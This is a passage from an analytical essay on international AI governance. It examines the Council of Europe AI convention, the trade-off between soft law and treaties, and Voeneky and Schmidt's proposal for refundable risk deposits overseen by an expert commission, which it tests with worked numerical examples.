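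According to activists cited by ABC News, most countries supported work towards a treaty, but the convention's consensus rule lets any single party block one. The obstacle was a few governments' unwillingness, which fits Voeneky's explanation better than the complaint by Brazil's ambassador that technology was moving faster than diplomacy.

The majority could negotiate elsewhere. Supporters of a ban on anti-personnel mines did so and had a treaty by 1997, without the United States, Russia or China. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons might stigmatise the weapons, but it would not bind the states that Voeneky and Schmidt regard as decisive. States can also leave a treaty, as Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states recently left the mine ban because they fear Russia.

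### The Council of Europe's treaty

States have had more success with civilian AI. The Council of Europe (2024) opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in Vilnius that September. It is the first binding international treaty on AI, and countries outside Europe can join.

Much of the treaty resembles what Voeneky asked for in 2020. It addresses states and uses the mandatory "shall". Each party must ensure that activities involving AI systems are consistent with its obligations to protect human rights, and must take measures on transparency, oversight and accountability for harm. The treaty also addresses the danger she saw in the OECD principles by barring parties from using their discretion over private companies to limit their existing human rights obligations.

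The treaty is much less specific than she wanted. It lets each state implement the chapter of principles in a way that suits its own legal system, and it has no detailed rules for brain data or any other sector. The preamble allows for further agreements on particular issues, so parties could add such rules later.

The treaty is weakest on private companies. Each party must apply it to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For other companies, a party need only "address risks and impacts" in a manner consistent with the treaty's purpose, either by applying the treaty's principles or by taking "other appropriate measures". Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, an entry in the Dutch government's treaty database, records that Norway will apply the principles to companies, the EU will do so through its AI Act, and Ukraine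 will take other measures. An employer's recruitment software would therefore fall under the principles in Norway, but Ukraine could address it differently.

The EU's choice means the treaty adds little to what European companies must already do. It could still make the AI Act harder to weaken, since the EU now relies on that law to meet an international obligation. But a party may amend its declaration at any time, so the EU could switch to other measures.

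The exemptions are also broad. The treaty does not cover national defence, so it cannot help with autonomous weapons. A party need not apply it to activities that protect its national security, though these must still comply with human rights law. Research and development is mostly exempt until a system is available for use, so the treaty would hardly apply to a company building superhuman AI in its laboratory. Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, expects the exemptions for national security and most private-sector activity to limit the treaty's effectiveness. States do have a duty regarding the private sector, so "exemption" is slightly too strong there, but the duty is so open-ended that the practical result may be similar.

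Enforcement depends mainly on the parties. They must report on what they have done, meet regularly and maintain independent oversight bodies at home. They must also make remedies available for human rights violations, as far as their existing obligations require. The treaty creates no court and no procedure for individual complaints.

The European Court of Human Rights could make up for some of this. Stoyanova (2025), in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, stresses that the treaty has to be understood in the context of the organisation that negotiated it, and argues that the treaty's principles can guide the development of human rights standards. The Court has sometimes drawn on treaties that the state before it had not ratified, so the convention could influence judgments even against a country that never joins. The convention would then work much like Voeneky's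 proposed declaration, by giving content to rights people can already enforce.

For now the treaty can work only in that way, because it is not in force. It needs five ratifications, at least three of them from member states of the Council of Europe, followed by a waiting period of at least three months. By late October 2026 it had 21 signatories, including the United States, Britain, Canada and Japan but not China. Overheid.nl lists only one ratification, by the EU in May. The EU is not a member of the Council of Europe, and no EU country has signed separately, so the missing ratifications will probably have to come from countries such as Norway, Switzerland or Britain.

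### The case for soft law

Supporters of soft law can argue that it is faster to adopt and easier to revise than a treaty. The OECD's expert group started work in 2018, and the organisation adopted its principles in 2019 and revised them in 2024. The Council of Europe's treaty has been open for signature for more than two years but has not taken effect, and any amendment will need its parties' consent. UNESCO's Recommendation also covers far more countries than the treaty. Governments may accept stronger language when it does not bind them. They opposed mass surveillance in the Recommendation, but the treaty lets them exclude national security activities.

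That last advantage is also soft law's weakness. China joined in adopting UNESCO's Recommendation but still runs one of the world's largest surveillance systems. We can infer little about what a government will do from a promise it can break without penalty. Soft law seems most useful where states already want similar things and need common definitions or methods, and least useful where one state gains by ignoring rules that others follow. The case for a treaty is strongest in the latter situation, which includes Voeneky and Schmidt's payment scheme and any limit on superhuman AI.

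States can also begin with soft law and make it binding later, which is how the main human rights treaties came about. The UN adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 1948 and the covenant on civil and political rights in 1966, and the covenant took effect in 1976, 28 years after the Declaration. At the same pace, UNESCO's 2021 Recommendation would lead to a binding AI treaty in 2049. Some of the experts Voeneky and Schmidt cite expected superhuman AI by 2050.

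## Which international institutions could govern high-risk AI?

A treaty on high-risk AI would need somebody to apply it to particular products. Voeneky and Schmidt propose a commission of independent experts, which would decide how much money a company must deposit before selling a product. The UN already has an expert panel on AI, but that panel has no power over companies.

### How adaptive regulation would work

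Suppose a company has developed a self-driving lorry. Self-driving vehicles are on the law's list of product types that look high-risk at first sight, so the company has to go to the commission. The experts examine data on this lorry and on similar products. If the lorry is entirely new, they choose test cases to produce the missing data.

If the experts confirm that the lorry is high-risk, they write loss scenarios, such as a fault that causes a motorway pile-up or a bad update that disables a whole fleet's brakes. They estimate the damage and probability of each scenario. They then use these estimates and the company's finances to calculate the "regulatory capital", which the company pays into a fund before the lorry goes on sale. If the lorry injures someone, the fund pays compensation out of that company's deposit, and the company owes whatever the deposit does not cover.

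To sell the lorry, the company also needs a test procedure that meets the commission's benchmark. After the launch, it must collect data on how the lorry performs. The experts use the data to review the product regularly, and can raise or lower the deposit. Schmidt and Vöneky (2021) make this review annual in *Neue Wege zur adaptiven Regulierung von Hochrisiko-KI-Technologien*, the German version of the chapter. If the lorry has caused no damage after perhaps five to ten years, the company gets its deposit back.

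Taken literally, that last condition is too strict, because a large fleet will injure somebody within ten years even if it drives far better than people do. The experts could address this by lowering the deposit as the evidence improves, but Voeneky and Schmidt do not specify how much damage a safe product may cause.

### The international version

A treaty could set up the scheme, and the commission would work under international law. It would publish its findings, which a state with the same tolerance of risk could apply directly, alongside its own approval procedure. Other states could adjust them. To support this freedom, Voeneky and Schmidt cite a German Constitutional Court ruling on nuclear power, which held that parliament may reassess a high-risk technology because public attitudes have changed, even if the facts have not. But the German version limits this freedom by holding self-driving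 cars to Voeneky's standard of human-level performance.

Schmidt and Voeneky leave open whether the commission would issue recommendations or legally binding decisions. Binding decisions are hard to reconcile with each state's freedom to adjust them. One solution would be to make the experts' estimates of damage and probability binding, and let each state decide how much risk to accept. Even then, a company selling in 50 countries might have to pay 50 deposits for the same lorry. A single global fund would avoid this, but states would have to agree on whose victims it pays first if it cannot pay them all.

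### Why the deposit matters

Voeneky and Schmidt argue that companies give too little weight to very large losses, because a company cannot lose more than it owns and other people bear any damage that remains after a bankruptcy.

In this example with invented numbers, a company owns 100 and is risk-neutral, meaning it cares only about its average result. It can develop one of two products, each with a 5 per cent chance of failing. The safer product gains 10 if it succeeds and loses 120 if it fails, while the riskier one gains 15 or loses 1,000.

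| | Safer product | Riskier product |
|---|---|---|
| Company's wealth if the product succeeds (95%) | 110 | 115 |
| Company's wealth if it fails (5%) | 0, with 20 unpaid | 0, with 900 unpaid |
| Average value to the company | 104.5 | 109.25 |
| Expected loss to others | 1 | 45 |
| Value after charging that loss | 103.5 | 64.25 |

Without regulation, the company picks the riskier product. It would do the same if failure cost a million, since it would be just as bankrupt. If it has to pay for the expected loss to others in advance, the safer product is clearly better.

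This result depends on both products failing equally often, as they do in Voeneky and Schmidt's model. If the riskier product failed 15 per cent of the time, the company would value it at only 97.75 and choose the safer one. Because they can go bankrupt, companies ignore how large a disaster would be, but they still have a reason to care how likely it is.

Voeneky and Schmidt calculate the deposit with this formula:

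ρ = (g / c) × P × ES

ρ is the deposit, and P is the probability that the company goes bankrupt. ES is the expected shortfall, the average amount by which losses exceed the company's assets if it goes bankrupt. The factor g is the cost to the public of each unit of unpaid loss, and c is the value the company's owners place on a unit of money today. If g and c are both 1, the formula gives 0.05 × 20 = 1 for the safer product and 0.05 × 900 = 45 for the riskier one, as in the table.

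The formula comes from research on banks. *Measuring Systemic Risk* (Acharya, Pedersen and colleagues, 2010) measures a bank's contribution to a crisis by how short of capital it is likely to be when the whole financial sector is short. Voeneky and Schmidt use only a simpler part of this approach, which covers a single company's bankruptcy, but they note that regulators could add effects on the whole system. Those effects would matter for AI if many companies built their products on the same model and it failed in all of them at once.

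### Would the deposit be large enough?

The bigger problem is that the banking formula is meant for a tax, which the bank doesn't get back, whereas Voeneky and Schmidt's deposit is refundable. In the example, the company would deposit 45 for the riskier product but lose it only if the product failed. The deposit therefore costs the company 5 per cent of 45 on average, or 2.25. The riskier product is then worth 107 to the company and the safer one 104.45, so the company again prefers the riskier one.

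Lost interest on the deposit could change this. In the example, the company would switch to the safer product if the lost interest came to more than about 6 per cent of the deposit over the whole period. That is realistic if the fund holds the money for five to ten years and pays no interest, but Voeneky and Schmidt do not discuss interest.

The deposit also covers little of the damage. If the riskier product fails, the company owes 1,000 but has only its own 100 and the deposit of 45, so 855 goes unpaid. Yet Voeneky and Schmidt write that the deposit would ensure compensation for all damage, and their case for lower safety thresholds depends on that claim.

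Both problems would disappear if the company deposited the full 900, though a company that owns 100 will struggle to raise that much. Its average cost would be 5 per cent of 900, which is the 45 it ought to pay, and the victims would receive everything they were owed. (In the formula, g would have to be 20 times c.)

Pooling the money doesn't solve this either. Deposits from twenty companies with the same product would total 900, enough to cover one failure, but then the other 19 could not get their money back. Voeneky and Schmidt prefer a separate account for each company, so that careful firms do not pay for reckless ones. If the whole fund were liable, they say, a careful company's home state would have to guarantee its refund. Taxpayers would have to make up the difference if a fund combined small deposits with full refunds and full compensation.

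### Could companies afford it?

Voeneky and Schmidt expect critics to object that AI companies, unlike banks, do not have this kind of capital. They reply that Google, Facebook and Apple do, and that start-ups can get it from investors, who will know that the money comes back if the product is safe. They see an advantage in relying on investors, who would have to consider risks that the company plays down.

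Their formula makes the first half of this reply irrelevant. A company that owns 10,000 can lose 1,000 without going bankrupt, so P is zero and it owes no deposit. A start-up with the same product would owe 45. This has some logic, because the large company can compensate victims from its own assets. But the scheme would put the heaviest burden on small companies and might help the largest ones dominate the market. A large company could also put a dangerous product into a subsidiary with few assets, so the commission would have to decide whose assets count.

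If private investors hesitate, the state could support a product that serves the common good. Schmidt and Vöneky cite the German state's purchase of a stake in the vaccine developer CureVac during the pandemic, and nuclear power, where the law effectively limits a German operator's liability to €2.5 billion and the state pays for damage beyond that. Nuclear power is an odd example, since a company that knows the state will pay for the worst accidents has the same weak incentives that the deposit is supposed to correct.

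Voeneky and Schmidt reject the obvious alternative, compulsory insurance, because insurers may not cover a new product they have little data on, and would charge extra to make a profit. Germany's law on genetic engineering provided for compulsory insurance, but the government never issued the rules needed to introduce it. A 2005 agreement on liability for environmental emergencies in Antarctica had not taken effect when they wrote, and they regard its insurance requirement as a major obstacle.

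The Antarctic example suggests a problem for Voeneky and Schmidt's own scheme too, because a duty to deposit money could just as easily put governments off a treaty. If insurers have too little data to price a risk, the commission will too. Voeneky and Schmidt suggest methods that work with a range of probabilities instead of a single figure, and extreme value theory, which estimates rare large losses from the more extreme part of the available data. These methods should work tolerably well for lorries, whose many small accidents provide data, but they are much less useful for a kind of disaster that has never happened.

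Two other objections are easier to answer. One is that "high-risk" is too vague. Voeneky and Schmidt reply that lawmakers would define the categories after consulting companies and researchers, and should start with the most obvious cases. The other is that it is too early to regulate. They reply that waiting for certainty may mean acting too late. This second reply is more convincing for their scheme than for most laws, because the commission can correct an early mistake at the next review.

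### Who would the experts be?

Governments already use expert commissions to assess drugs and genetic engineering, and Voeneky and Schmidt see no reason why AI should be different. They would appoint people from several disciplines, require experts to disclose their links to companies, and exclude those with close ties from the commission or from particular decisions.

The OECD drafted its AI principles with a group of about 50 experts, including people from IBM, Microsoft, Google, Facebook and DeepMind. In 2020, Voeneky objected that their advice was not entirely independent and proposed three separate groups: experts with no financial links to companies, experts who work for companies, and members of civil society. Each group would write its own recommendations, and governments would compare them and choose or combine the most convincing.

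Voeneky intended this approach for drafting general principles, but it would also suit drafting the commission's rules and benchmarks. Corporate experts often know the products best, and keeping the groups separate lets a government see where corporate advice differs from everyone else's. The approach would probably be too slow for reviewing every product each year. It also leaves the final choice to governments, which may prefer the corporate advice if they want to attract the industry.

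When experts disagree about a deposit, Voeneky and Schmidt would give more weight to those with better records. Suppose one expert's estimates imply a deposit of 40 and another's imply 100, and the second expert's past estimates have a variance four times as large. The first gets a weight of 80 per cent and the second 20 per cent, so the deposit is 52. They argue that always taking the highest figure would be easier to manipulate.

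The record itself is the weak point, because someone who always predicts no catastrophe looks accurate until one happens. The commission also depends on data that the company collects about its own product, and the company gets its deposit back only if those data show no damage. Outside inspectors would need access to the company's original records, but Voeneky and Schmidt do not provide for this access.

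They also don't explain who would appoint an international commission. For a national commission, they want an act of parliament to set the number of experts, their backgrounds, and the procedures for appointments and decisions, but there is no world parliament to do this internationally. National parliaments could approve the rules when they ratify the treaty, but governments would probably still disagree about who gets the seats.

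### Can money deal with an existential risk?

Voeneky and Schmidt argue that any company will want to build superhuman AI because the possible gains are unlimited, even though the possible losses are too. With an unlimited loss, their formula gives an unlimited deposit, which amounts to a ban on selling the system. This might discourage some investors from funding its development.

But the scheme is much better suited to dangerous products than to dangerous research, because the deposit is due only before a product enters the market, and Voeneky and Schmidt expressly exclude research and development. A company would never have to pay the deposit for a system that it used only internally or lost control of in its laboratory. Compensation is also useless if nobody is left to receive it. Voeneky and Schmidt write that guidelines for controlling the development of such systems are urgently needed,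 but their scheme contains none.

### How does the commission compare with other bodies?

In an April 2025 talk, whose abstract appears on the University of Freiburg's *Workshops, Presentations and Lecture Series* page, Voeneky pointed to loopholes in the EU AI Act and asked whether other approaches should be used to reduce certain risks. She also stressed that regulating new technology is hard even within the EU, because member states' interests differ. A worldwide commission would face much larger differences.

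| Body | Power | Membership | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voeneky and Schmidt's commission | Assesses products and sets deposits | Independent experts, under a treaty | Academic proposal |
| UN scientific panel on AI | Reports on research | 40 experts serving in a personal capacity | Created in August 2025 |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | Promotes cooperation and common standards | States that choose to join | Proposed by China in July 2025 |
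| AI agency modelled on the nuclear agency | Inspects companies or data centres | States that join a treaty | Various proposals |

The UN General Assembly created the scientific panel through Resolution 79/325, together with a Global Dialogue on AI Governance where states discuss the issues. The resolution is not binding, as CIVICUS Lens' *AI governance* points out, so it cannot legally prohibit technologies that facilitate mass surveillance, although Telecom Live's *AI and the global rights mandate* describes it as doing so. CIVICUS Lens thinks the discussions could eventually lead to binding rules.

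The panel summarises evidence for governments and does not deal with military AI. It could give Voeneky and Schmidt's commission general evidence about risks, but it does not approve products and cannot make a company hand over data. Its lack of these powers may make it easier to protect the panel's independence, which the EU regards as a priority, because companies and governments would have far more reason to pressure experts whose decisions cost money.

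China has proposed an organisation of states, possibly based in Shanghai. It emphasised common standards and help for developing countries, and did not propose anything like a deposit or a product review. The organisation would include China, one of the two leading AI powers, but the other, the United States, is unlikely to join a body that China hosts and leads.

States that stay out are a problem for any such body. GPPi (2026), a Berlin think tank, likewise expects the success of the Council of Europe's AI convention to depend on countries outside the Council's usual circle. Voeneky and Schmidt's scheme could rely on market access, as the treaty on modified organisms does, because member states could demand the deposit from foreign companies too. This would work better for lorries than for a model that anyone can download. Voeneky and Schmidt also don't specify what would happen to a member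 state that did not require the deposit from its own companies.

A post on Völkerrechtsblog, a forum for international lawyers, starts from China's initiative and argues that AI needs a dedicated institution, just as nuclear technology led states to create the International Atomic Energy Agency. That agency inspects countries to check that they do not divert nuclear material to weapons, and can report violations to the UN Security Council. An AI agency with similar powers could examine laboratories before a product exists, the stage at which the deposit scheme is weakest. AI would be harder to track than uranium because anyone with access to a model can copy it, but inspectors could at least count specialised chips and visit large data centres.

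The nuclear precedent has a serious flaw as a model for governing AI. The United States, Russia, China, Britain and France may keep nuclear weapons under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and they accept inspections only at civilian sites they choose to offer. An AI agency with the same exemption would inspect most of the world but not the American and Chinese laboratories that build the most powerful systems.
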